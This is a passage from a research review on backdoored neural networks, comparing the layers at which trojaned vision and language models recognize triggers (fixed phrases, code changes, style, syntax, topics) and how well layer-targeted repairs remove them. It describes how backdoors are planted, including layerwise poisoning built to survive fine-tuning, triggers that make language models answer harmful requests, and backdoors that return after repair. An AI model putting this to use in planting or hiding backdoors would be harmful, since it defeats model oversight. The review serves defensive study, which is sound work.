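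| BadNets, all-to-all or untargeted | ResNet-18 | Separation in t-SNE plots | Visible at layer 6 | Hou and colleagues |
| WaNet, all-to-all | ResNet-18 | Separation in t-SNE plots | Unclear at most layers | Hou and colleagues |
| WaNet | ResNet-18 | Similarity to the target class | Layer 7 | Jebreel and colleagues |
| Input-aware | ResNet-18 | Similarity to the target class | Partly detectable from layer 1 | Jebreel and colleagues |
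| Patches | CLIP | Direct contribution to the output | Attention heads, mostly in the last layer | He and colleagues |
| Image-wide perturbations | CLIP | Direct contribution to the output | MLPs in several late layers | He and colleagues |
| Concepts | CLIP | Training only the last layers | No onset measured; needs more than six trainable layers for an ASR near 100% | Hu and colleagues |

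## At what depth language models recognize phrases, structure, style and meaning

The simple expectation is that a language model recognizes a fixed phrase within a few layers, a sentence structure somewhat later, and a style or topic later still. Nearly all careful measurements are of fixed phrases, and they mostly find early recognition. There is much less evidence for structure, style and meaning, and researchers have more often assumed late recognition than measured it.

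### Where a Latin phrase comes together

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the layer at which the Gaperon models put together the Latin phrases that switch them from English to French or German. They took 1,000 English passages from web pages newer than the models' training data and cut each one off after 20 to 100 words. In one run a real trigger followed the passage, and in the other a fake Latin phrase of the same length did. They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer and one trigger token at a time. Their measure was the change in the log probability of $y$, the first token of the French or German continuation:

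$$\Delta_\ell = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, layer } \ell \text{ patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

If a patch raised the probability of the French word from 1% to 50%, for example, $\Delta_\ell$ would be $\ln 50$, or about 3.9.

The information that distinguishes the real phrase from a fake one is spread over several tokens at the input but soon collects at the last trigger token. Lasnier and colleagues estimate that this happens 7.5% to 25% of the way through the network, across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In the 8B model, it had happened for both triggers by 7.5% to 12.5%, or roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32. That agrees fairly well with Reese and colleagues' probes on Llama 2 7B, another 32-layer model, where performance leveled off after layer 4.

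The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception. Its signal first appeared at a token in the middle of the phrase and moved to the last token only around layer 12. That is past the first 25% of the network, since even the 8B model has only 32 layers. The range of 7.5% to 25% therefore holds for this trigger only if the signal's first appearance counts as recognition. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that an induction head, an attention head that copies information from earlier in the text, moved the signal. The 1B model had seen little German in training, but they did not test whether that explains the exception.

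In the 24B model, the signal formed in the first four to seven layers. Lasnier and colleagues take this as a sign that recognition needs a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed fraction of the network's depth. This is plausible, because joining word fragments into words and words into a phrase takes a certain number of steps, and a deeper network doesn't need more of them. But two to four layers were enough in the 8B model, so the number may grow somewhat with model size. Three models from one family, all trained on the same phrases, can't settle the question.

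### How nine tokens become one signal

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model by replacing it with noise and restoring only the last position. Recovery rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger positions worked from layer 0, so the information is already present in the early layers, and layers 3 to 7 only bring it to the last position.

Their range starts and ends slightly later than Lasnier and colleagues' range for the same model. The corruption method probably explains part of the gap. Recovery at layer 3 looked far worse with noise than with common English words, and a fake Latin phrase is an ordinary input, like English words.

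No single attention head does the gathering. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the best recovered only 2% to 3% of the French signal. The top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. A head with a small effect could still be necessary, because if the model depends on information from several heads at once, restoring only one in a corrupt run has little effect, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a backdoor that needs two components.

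The scrambled trigger contains the same nine tokens in random order, and none of the 128 heads had a noticeable effect with it. The last position attended mainly to the later trigger tokens in the real phrase, with weights of up to about 0.12, but its attention had no clear focus in the scrambled phrase. Restoring the last position also gave completely different results for the two phrases from layer 4 onward. Layer 4 is probably the best single estimate of where this model distinguishes the trigger from its parts.

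Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each Latin word from its fragments, a step that depends on the fragments' order, and then add the three words together at the last position. Addition gives the same result in any order, which would explain why most reorderings of the words still work. It doesn't explain why the full reversal works less often, and they can only suggest that reversal puts the words at positions the later heads aren't tuned to.

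Some gathering may continue well after layer 7. In another test, Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger tokens. Blocking it in every layer prevented the switch to French. Blocking it in only the last layers had no effect, but as they extended the block toward earlier layers, the French signal weakened gradually until the block reached layer 17. Patching the attention output of layer 17 also recovered about 22% of the signal, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, but zeroing that output did not suppress the trigger enough to confirm its importance. Layer 17 is hard to interpret because the last position is itself a trigger token, so the blocking test may also have stopped it from attending to itself.

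### What the language probes missed

After the trigger's signal is gathered at the last position, it stays there, and no MLP adds to it until the final one. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, then applied the probes to prompts with the trigger. The probes confidently classified ordinary French as French at every layer. But for triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero in layers 17 to 26 and returned to about 1 only at the last layer, where the MLP turns the signal into French words.

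The signal was still active in those layers, since corrupting the last position stopped the French output. Corrupting it with English words removed about 95% of the effect at the layers tested (5, 15 and 31). Kulumba and colleagues describe the last position as a bottleneck with no parallel route. That is partly due to the architecture, which computes the next word from the last position alone. They tested the other eight trigger positions only from layer 28 onward, so we don't know exactly at which layer the output stopped depending on them.

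Kulumba and colleagues' summary goes further and describes the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural language direction, meaning that it has no component along the line from English to French. The body of the paper is more cautious and calls this a potential explanation. To check it, they took the difference $d_i$ between the activations of the two sentences in each pair and asked whether the 30 differences pointed the same way:

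$$c_\ell = \frac{2}{30\cdot 29}\sum_{i<j}\cos\left(d_i^\ell, d_j^\ell\right)$$

A value near 1 means there is a stable direction from English to French, and a value near 0 means the pairs point in unrelated directions. They found a stable direction only in layers 0 to 5. They concede that layers 16 to 29, where the trigger was hardest to see, had no stable direction for the trigger to be orthogonal to, so they treat the interventions as their main evidence.

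The mismatch may have a simpler explanation. The probes learned to detect whether the text *so far* is French, and a triggered prompt contains only English and Latin, so "English" is close to the right answer. A probe trained on English requests for a French reply might have detected the plan to write French. Antoun and colleagues' sparse autoencoders did have features that detected the same trigger almost perfectly at layer 15. The result suggests that looking for a backdoor's output language is an unreliable way to find it, but doesn't show that the trigger is hidden from other methods.

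### Why attention studies find late layers

Lasnier and colleagues also patched individual attention heads, and in the 8B model the most important ones were mostly in the last third of the network. This is compatible with their finding that the trigger forms early, because patching by layer and position shows where the words of the trigger have been combined, whereas patching one head's output shows how much that head alone changes the next word. A head in layer 27 can therefore matter a great deal for writing French even if it plays no part in recognizing the Latin trigger.

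To see whether these heads also handle ordinary language, they repeated the test without triggers, comparing English passages with passages in the language of the continuation. They took the ten most important heads from each test and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index. If two sets of ten share $x$ heads, the index is

$$J = \frac{x}{20-x}$$

The overlap index between trigger heads and language heads was 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the model and language, or three to six shared heads out of ten. The index expected by chance is less than 0.01. Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers, used many of the same heads, so the poisoning didn't create them. The French and German triggers shared more heads in larger models, with an index of 0.18 in the 1B model, 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B.

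Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers hijack existing language circuits. This can be reconciled with the hidden signal in layers 17 to 26, because three heads that stood out in both of their tests for French are in later layers, 27 and 30. The model may carry the trigger's signal separately through the middle layers and pass it to its ordinary language circuits near the end.

The causal evidence for the shared heads is uneven, though. Ablating them made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given those models several ways to produce it. Some overlap is also expected when the attacker's output is ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would also reuse existing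 circuits.

Other studies have found late changes by comparing a poisoned model with a clean one. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and found that the backdoor altered attention in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the processing of the trigger with everything else that poisoned training changed. The objection is sound, but a tester can address it by running both models with and without the trigger and checking whether the trigger makes more difference in the poisoned one. Late attention changes found this way would be evidence about the trigger, though they could still come from the heads that produce the output.

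*Apple of Sodom* (2022) gives an example from a model that turns sentences into vectors. In the sentence "I love the cf music", the poisoned model's [CLS] token attended strongly to the trigger "cf" in the last four layers, while the clean model's [CLS] didn't in any layer. This is only one sentence, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that the model used the information from that token. Still, the example suggests that a one-word trigger, which is decodable at its own position before the first layer, can take most of the network's layers to reach [CLS], the position that decides the answer.

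### Planting the backdoor at a different depth

The layer at which a network recognizes a fixed trigger can depend on how the attacker planted it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) compared the [CLS] activations of clean and triggered sentences at four layers of BERT. With ordinary fine-tuning, or with an earlier attack called RIPPLe, the activations stayed similar in the lower layers. With the paper's own attack, which poisons the weights layer by layer, they differed from the first layers on. The attack was designed to make the backdoor survive later fine-tuning, which mostly changes the top layers.

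The layers a backdoor depends on can also change after the attacker plants it, so the trigger's words alone don't determine them. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a defense that adds known backdoors to a language model that already has an unknown one. To find the critical layers, which are those the backdoors depend on, it replaces a single attention head's pattern with uniform attention, so that the head no longer selects particular tokens. Doing this in the critical layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. After the defender added new backdoors at layer 4, the critical layers moved there from layer 18.

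Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied small backdoored models with at most half a billion parameters. A phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with a user's wrong answer to a geography question. Khilar reset the weights of some layers to their values from before the fine-tuning and checked whether the backdoor survived. Resetting any four neighboring layers did not remove it. Resetting the early layers together did, but this took 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third.

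Khilar places the behavior in roughly the first eight layers and cites Lasnier and colleagues' range as independent support. That support is only loose, because Lasnier and colleagues measured where a signal forms in the activations, while Khilar's resets show where training stored weights that the backdoor needs. Fifteen layers is also almost half of the 32-layer network used in most of Khilar's experiments. The redundancy is still a useful result, because a test that reset or ablated one layer at a time would have found no important layer.

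Measuring only a few layers can also hide early trigger recognition. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. It compared activations at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31, and found that by layers 11 and 21 the activations for triggered requests had begun to move away from those for other harmful requests and toward those for harmless ones. This shows the model treating a harmful request as harmless, but it could have recognized the trigger at any point before that. Because the study measured nothing between layers 1 and 11, its result is compatible with all the early estimates above.

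### Comments and code structure

A fair comparison of trigger types has to use the same model throughout. An experiment posted in July 2026 compared eight triggers in CodeGen-350M, a 20-layer model that writes Python. The experimenters trained 61 versions of it with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Each version had 80 additions, four per layer. Three of the triggers were comments of the kind a programmer might leave in a file. The other five were changes to the code, such as renaming a variable, writing a number as a sum or inserting a line that does nothing.

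The comments are fixed strings, so they are closer to Gaperon's Latin phrases than to a topic. Most of the code changes also insert a fixed piece of text, such as a particular variable name. The experimenters call the comments semantic and the code changes syntactic, which is misleading for a study of depth. The clearest case of a trigger that depends on structure alone is writing 10 as 5 + 5.

The models didn't always learn the trigger they were given. Versions trained on a single code change often fired on other code changes that weren't in their training data. One trained only on renamed variables did so 42% to 50% of the time, which suggests it had learned to react to odd-looking code. Backdoors trained on comments were much more specific, but plain English paraphrases of the comments still activated them 14.5% to 22% of the time, compared with about 2% for code without a trigger. Those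 models had apparently learned a little of what the comments meant.

Four measurements bear on depth, and they don't agree on a layer:

| Measurement | Comment triggers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest differences in attention | Layers 3, 4 and 6 | Layers 0, 3, 9 and 16 |
| Layers where zeroing the MLP lowered the ASR by more than 5 points | 11 to 13 | 8 to 19 |
| Most-changed weights | Attention output, led by layers 18 and 17 | MLP input, led by layers 18 and 17 |
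| Additions to remove before the backdoor is gone | 10 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

The attention differences come closest to measuring recognition. For the comments, they were largest at a relative depth of 0.15 to 0.30, which overlaps the range for Gaperon's phrases. For the code changes, they were spread over most of the network.

The ablation counts are weaker evidence. The experimenters used 40 prompts per trigger, so a layer could count as causal if zeroing it changed the result for three of them. Two of the code changes worked on only 7 of the 40 prompts (17.5%) before any ablation. Zeroing layer 0 stopped all three comment triggers completely, but that layer may be necessary for everything the model does. Lamparth and Reuel found that ablating the first attention module of their toy models made the output incoherent. Without a score for ordinary code during the ablation, readers can't distinguish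 general damage from an effect on the backdoor.

Poisoned training changed the same five layers most for both types of trigger, layers 18, 17, 15, 16 and 14, in that order. The weights that changed most were in the attention output for comment triggers and in the MLP input for code-change triggers. If recognizing structure required later layers than recognizing fixed text, the two lists of layers should differ, but they only show where training changed the network most, not where the network detects triggers.

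The experimenters tried to remove the backdoors by deleting additions, starting with the most changed. Deleting five stopped every code-change trigger but left the comment triggers with attack success rates (ASR) of 50%, 87.5% and 65%. Deleting ten cut these to 2.5%, 0% and 0%. The experimenters conclude that backdoors based on code structure are more fragile. Those backdoors were also much weaker before any deletions, averaging an ASR of 31% against 91% for comments at the same poisoning rate.

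Deleting whole layers brought the three comment triggers below 5% after one, three and four layers, while the code changes took five layers to reach zero. The trigger that fell when layer 18 alone was deleted had stayed at 87.5% after the first five deletions of attention outputs. Zeroing the MLP in layer 18 had also stopped it, so it probably depended on that MLP, which the ranking by size of change had missed.

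### Sentence structure and style

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the two usual attacks for testing triggers without a fixed phrase, and tries to remove both by pruning. Hidden Killer uses a language model to rewrite each poisoned sentence into one rare template: a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a period. For example, "The film bored me" might become "When I saw it, the film bored me." StyleBkd uses another model to rewrite the text in the style of the Bible or of poetry while keeping its meaning, and reaches an attack success rate above 90%.

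The argument that networks recognize these triggers late comes largely from research on ordinary grammar. *SynGhost* (2024) tested how well each layer of BERT represents sentence structure. In one test, a probe had to predict whether a verb was singular or plural when other nouns stood between it and its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Layers 6 to 9 of 12 mostly did best, and the best layer was deeper when there were more intervening nouns. The lowest layers represented structure poorly.

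BERT may not need layers 6 to 9 to recognize a syntactic trigger, because a backdoor doesn't require the model to parse the sentence. Every sentence in the Hidden Killer template opens with a subordinate clause, so a word like "when" or "if" near the start and a comma soon after might be enough. Similarly, reduced color depth affects a whole image but is visible in a few pixels. Sentences that begin with "when" but don't follow the template would be a good test of whether a model uses this shortcut.

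Style offers even more shortcuts. *ParaFuzz* (2023) notes that a Shakespearean or biblical style depends partly on vocabulary, including old-fashioned words, and partly on sentence structure and tone. A model could detect "thee" and "unto" in its first layer. According to the same paper, Hidden Killer is harder to detect because its trigger doesn't show in the vocabulary.

The most direct measurement comes from Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*. They poisoned 5% of a set of film reviews labeled as positive or negative, either by inserting the meaningless word "bb" or by rewriting the review in biblical style. They then froze the weights of RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time. With layers 0 to 4, the classifier's loss was extremely low on poisoned reviews for both triggers but much higher on clean reviews,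 because judging whether a review is positive takes information that only the later layers provide.

So biblical style was readable about as early as a nonsense word, which is evidence against the expected order. But three details of the setup limit what the experiment shows about trojaned networks. First, RoBERTa was frozen and never learned the backdoor, so the result shows what information is available in an ordinary model's early layers, not where a trojaned model would recognize the style. Second, the classifier included a whole transformer layer, so it could combine words in ways a linear probe can't. Third, a model had rewritten the poisoned reviews but not the clean ones, so the classifier may have detected traces of machine rewriting. Rewriting the clean reviews in a neutral style with the same model would control for that.

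That experiment didn't include a syntactic trigger, but Tang and colleagues' defense provides some indirect evidence. They attach the small classifier, which they call a honeypot, to layer 1 while fine-tuning the model on data that may contain poison. The honeypot quickly learns whatever is easy to learn from early features. For each training example, the method then compares the two losses:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{loss of the honeypot on } x}{\text{recent average loss of the main model}}$$

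If $W(x)$ is below 0.1, the main model ignores the example. The defense can therefore work only if the honeypot can recognize poisoned examples from the output of layer 1. These are the results for the base-size RoBERTa on the film reviews:

| Trigger | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, honeypot at layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100 | 6.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 | 7.7 |
| Biblical style | 100 | 20.9 |
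| Sentence template | 100 | 22.9 |

The large fall for the sentence template suggests that much of the information needed to recognize it is available after one or two layers. Style and structure keep a higher ASR than inserted words, which could mean that they are harder to detect at layer 1, but could equally be an effect of the rewriting. If a paraphrase makes a negative review sound less negative, a clean model will sometimes give it the attacker's label. Measuring a clean model's ASR on the same rewritten reviews would distinguish these explanations.

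Tang and colleagues also tested the honeypot at other layers, but only with word triggers. The honeypot kept the attack success rate below 10% at layers 0 to 3 and worked less well at layers 4 to 6. Repeating this with the other two triggers would have been a better test of whether those triggers need more depth.

Comparing a phrase trigger with a style trigger is also difficult because it's unclear which token to probe. The model can't recognize a phrase before its last token, whereas evidence of a style builds up over the whole text. A probe on the last token of a long passage could find a style trigger in an early layer simply because attention had many archaic words to draw on, while the same trigger might seem to need more layers in a short passage. In Karayalçin and colleagues' account of images, leaving a trace in every token is what lets a trigger reach [CLS] early.

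### Meaning

The evidence is thinnest for triggers that depend on what a text is about. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 7B. With one kind, the model expresses a biased opinion whenever a prompt concerns a chosen topic, such as abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. With the other, the prompt must also contain a specific word, such as "truck" or "debug". The paper calls these words "syntactic triggers", although they have nothing to do with sentence structure.

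Das and colleagues hypothesize that a topic trigger is spread across the prompt and produces more diffuse representations, while a fixed trigger word mainly changes the weights for that word. If so, removing a topic trigger should damage the model more. They tested this with a defense that fine-tunes the model to make its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. Afterward, the models with topic triggers did tend to score lower on a general knowledge test.

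However, the damage varied a lot among the topic triggers themselves. It was greatest for a backdoor trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and least for one trained on text from GPT-4, so the training method may explain as much as the trigger does. Das and colleagues also measured only the models' outputs. A topic that is "diffuse" in their sense, spread over many tokens, could still be decodable in an early layer. A politician's name is nearly a fixed phrase anyway. A better test would use prompts that refer to the person without any usual name or title, then probe each layer for the topic in both the trojaned model and a clean one.

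### The measurements side by side

The tests differ too much for a direct ranking of trigger types. The Gaperon rows are the most comparable with each other.

| Trigger | Model | Test | Onset or affected layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin phrases | Gaperon 8B, 32 layers | Patching real against fake triggers | About layers 2 to 4 | Lasnier and colleagues |
| Latin phrases | Gaperon 24B | Patching real against fake triggers | First 4 to 7 layers | Lasnier and colleagues |
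| German-switching phrase | Gaperon 1B | Patching real against fake triggers | Reaches the last trigger token around layer 12 | Lasnier and colleagues |
| French-switching phrase | Gaperon 8B | Restoring the last position | Layers 3 to 7 | Kulumba and colleagues |
| French-switching phrase | Gaperon 8B | Restoring one MLP's output | Layer 31, where the output forms | Kulumba and colleagues |
| Fixed phrases | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | Linear probe at the last token | Levels off after layer 4 | Reese and colleagues |
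| Two-word phrases | Small language models | Resetting early weights | First 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models | Khilar |
| The word "cf" | Sentence-embedding model | Attention from [CLS] | Last four layers | *Apple of Sodom* |
| Fixed comments | CodeGen-350M, 20 layers | Differences in attention | Layers 3, 4 and 6 | July 2026 experiment |
| Code changes | CodeGen-350M | Differences in attention | Layers 0, 3, 9 and 16 | July 2026 experiment |
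| The word "bb" | RoBERTa, 12 layers, not trojaned | Nonlinear probe | Readable at layers 0 to 4 | Tang and colleagues |
| Biblical style | RoBERTa, not trojaned | Nonlinear probe | Readable at layers 0 to 4 | Tang and colleagues |
| Sentence template | RoBERTa | Honeypot at layer 1 | No onset measured; ASR falls to 22.9% | Tang and colleagues |
| Topics | Llama 2 7B | Outputs only | No layer measured | Das and colleagues |

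## Choosing which layers to repair

A defender who knows where a network recognizes its trigger must still choose which layers to repair. The repair could target the layers that detect the trigger, those that carry its signal, the layer that turns the signal into an output, or the whole network. The strongest published results come from methods that change every layer, but hardly any studies of these methods tried the same repair on only a few chosen layers. Whether choosing layers improves a repair is therefore mostly untested.

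### Four places to intervene

| Where to repair | What the defender needs | What the repair may damage |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that detect the trigger | The trigger, and ideally a clean network with the same architecture | Basic features that all later layers use |
| Layers that carry the signal | The trigger and some clean inputs | Anything else the network represents in the same direction |
| Layer that produces the output | Clean data | Ordinary outputs of the same kind |
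| Every layer | Clean data, and preferably the trigger or an estimate of it | Knowledge that the clean data don't cover |

Repairing the layers that detect the trigger could keep its signal from forming, so later layers couldn't use it. But detection may rely on features that a clean network also has, such as a filter for white squares, and deleting those would harm ordinary recognition. Detection can also span many layers. In one of Khilar's small language models, the backdoor persisted until the reset covered 15 layers.

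A repair can target the backdoor signal rather than a whole layer. Karayalçin and colleagues removed one direction from the weights of vision transformers, which stopped most attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. Antoun and colleagues did something similar by ablating features in Gaperon's early and middle layers. Both methods needed the trigger but not a clean network. Wiping the whole last position of a language model also stops the attack, but it destroys the rest of the prompt's information along with the signal.

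The output layer is easy to find because the architecture fixes its position, but the backdoor also overlaps most with ordinary behavior there. In Gaperon, for example, the final MLP produces both triggered and ordinary French. Replacing layers outright requires a trusted copy, which few defenders have. The FedSurrogate server has one only because honest clients keep sending updates.

Repairing every layer requires no measurement of depth, but it can reduce accuracy on clean images. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, using a CLIP model backdoored with a BadNets patch. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean images with captions cut the ASR from 84.5% to 13.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 61.7% to 51.4%.

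### Repairs to the last layers

Early defenses concentrated on the end of the network. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger. In 2018, Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning, which targets such neurons. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active neurons in that layer, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Fine-pruning works best when the backdoor has its own neurons, because neurons that respond to both the trigger and ordinary images are active on clean data, so pruning keeps them.

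Retraining only the final classifier is even simpler, but it can fail in at least two ways. Suppose, for example, that the earlier layers reduce each image to three numbers. Clean airplanes come out as (1, 0, 0) and clean dogs as (0, 1, 0).

- If dogs with the trigger come out as (1, 0, 0), they are identical to airplanes by this point. No classifier can label them "dog" and still label airplanes correctly.
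- If they come out as (0, 1, 5), the third number gives them away. But it is zero for every clean image, so fine-tuning on clean images never changes the classifier's weight for it. A weight that turned the 5 into "airplane" before will still do so afterward.

The Instagram filter backdoor that Zhuang and colleagues tested may be a real case of overlapping features, since it still worked with a clean final layer.

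*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) therefore changes the features as well as the classifier. A defender without the trigger can't observe the backdoor's features, so the method pushes the classifier's weights $w$ away from their original values $w^{\mathrm{ori}}$ instead:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\mathrm{ori}}\rangle$$

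The first term is the ordinary loss on clean data. The second is a penalty that is smaller when the new weights point in a different direction from the old ones. In the example, if the original weight for the third number was 2, the penalty pushes it down even though clean images provide no reason to change it. The other weights change too, so the earlier layers have to produce different features to keep classifying clean images correctly. The method therefore changes the whole network, although it starts from the last layer.

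### Backdoors that come back

A backdoor can remain in a network even when the ASR is low after such a repair. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took convolutional networks that five defenses had repaired and retrained them briefly on 1,000 images. A few of these images, less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, had the trigger and the attacker's label. The repaired networks quickly relearned the attack, while a clean network learned almost nothing from the same retraining in five epochs. The ASR returned to about 82% on average after a pruning defense called ANP and about 85% after feature shift tuning, two of the best defenses by the usual measure. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor in repaired networks without changing any weights, by adding small perturbations to triggered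 images, which raised the ASR by about 66 points on average.

One repair kept the attack success rate (ASR) low even after retraining. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the trojaned network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the ASR averaged 99.1% before the repair, 1.3% after it and 2.2% after the retraining.

To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of the trojaned network $W_0$ with those of a repaired one $W_1$:

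$$W_t = (1-t)W_0 + tW_1$$

For most defenses, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the trojaned network's share passed one half. When the defense trained on the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until that share reached about 80%. The other defenses apparently stopped at the first weights that gave a low ASR, which were still close to those of the trojaned network.

Min and colleagues' own defense, Path-Aware Minimization, moves the weights further from those of the trojaned network. It first reconstructs an approximate trigger. It then computes each training update at a point slightly closer to the trojaned network, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the current weights. On the same ResNet-18 networks, the attack success rate averaged 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after retraining, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the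 attack success rate after retraining was 7.5%.

These experiments didn't compare layers, so they don't show which layers still hold parts of a backdoor after repair. A plausible explanation is that some layers still detected the trigger and retraining only had to reconnect them to the output. Probing the repaired networks would test that. Min and colleagues left language models to future work. The main results for the newer defenses described below are ASRs measured right after the repair.

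### Subtracting the backdoor

Abdelraheem and colleagues' own method needs no choice of layer. They fine-tune the trojaned network $\theta_b$ on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor and gives weights $\theta_{b+t}$. The change in the weights is an estimate of the backdoor, and they subtract a multiple of it from the trojaned network:

$$\hat\tau = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta = \theta_b - \alpha\hat\tau$$

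They choose $\alpha$ on a validation set. With 2,000 triggered images, the method gave these results for CLIP vision transformers trained on ImageNet, where 3% of the data was poisoned:

| Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.6 | 2.0 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| Blended noise | 99.9 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| WaNet warp | 99.9 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 65.8 |

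A change estimated from one network also worked on others. The patch vector from the ImageNet network cut the attack success rate from 91.2% to 1.0% in a network trained on another dataset, where the same patch led to a different label. This suggests that the vector removes a step that occurs before the label is determined, such as detecting the patch or suppressing the image's real content.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. In the CLIP model that lost about ten points of accuracy to fine-tuning, subtraction with a reconstructed patch lowered the ASR to 0.3% while reducing accuracy by only 1.4 points. It was less reliable in a larger CLIP model, where the ASR was still 15.3%. This approach can't be used against BadCLIP, a patch attack designed for CLIP, because the reconstruction method can't detect it.

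The vector contains a separate change for every layer, so a researcher could easily subtract it from only a few blocks. Abdelraheem and colleagues subtract all of it in their main experiments, which don't show whether subtracting a well-chosen part would work as well and avoid the three-point drop in accuracy that came with removing the patch.

### Defenses for language models

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* selects neurons rather than layers. The backdoors it targets make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The defender first searches for short strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones, then compares each MLP neuron's average activation with these strings ($A_{\text{trig}}$) and without them ($A_{\text{normal}}$). The main rule selects a neuron if both activations are positive and

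$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

For Llama 2 7B, $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 3 to 4.5 qualifies, but one that rises from 10 to 11.5 doesn't, because it increases by only 15%. In some of the weight matrices, a second rule selects neurons whose activation changes sign. The method then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor, which the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

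Across five models and four attacks, this lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) for the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5% while changing about 0.1% of the neurons. Llama 2 7B had the highest remaining ASR of the five models, at 10.5%. Of the seven other defenses, fine-tuning on safe answers had the lowest average ASR, 22.6%, and it did slightly better than this method on Qwen2.5 (1.2% against 1.5%).

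The method applies its rules in every layer, and the study's comparison of layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 did not guide the repair. In that comparison, harmful requests looked much the same with and without the trigger at layer 1, but by layer 31 triggered requests resembled harmless ones more than they resembled other harmful ones. The study didn't test a version limited to the layers where this shift happens. The closest test varied which of the three weight matrices in each MLP the method could change, and leaving one out usually weakened the defense.

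*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* did test a rule based on depth. It removed attention heads from BERT models that classified film reviews, without using the trigger, and then fine-tuned them on clean reviews. One version removed 20% of the heads in early layers and up to 80% in the deepest, on the assumption that backdoors depend more on deep layers. The label flip rate is the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the model calls positive:

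| Repair | Sentence template: label flip rate (%) | Biblical or poetic style: label flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean reviews | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| The same with a higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| Pruning by gradient, in any layer | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Pruning chosen by reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 28.1 |
| Pruning weighted toward deep layers | 37.4 | 33.0 |

Pruning mostly deep layers did worse than pruning by gradient for both triggers. This is weak evidence against choosing by depth, because the two methods also differed in whether they ranked heads by variance or by gradient. A higher learning rate alone did nearly as well as the best pruning method. All the repairs left flip rates near 30%, though some of those flips may come from rewriting the reviews rather than from the backdoor.

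In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found a reason to expect a shared target in the later layers. They trained two backdoors with the same purpose into one model and compared the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the early layers, the similarity depended on the type of trigger. From the middle layers on, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 when a word trigger was paired with a style or sentence-structure trigger. Some of this similarity must come from the output, since both triggers make the model comply with harmful requests.

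Their defense uses the overlap. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same purpose, then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this trigger. The unknown backdoor mostly disappears as well. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the defender receives a finished model:

| Unknown trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after fine-tuning on refusals only (%) | ASR after the dummy defense (%) |
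|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
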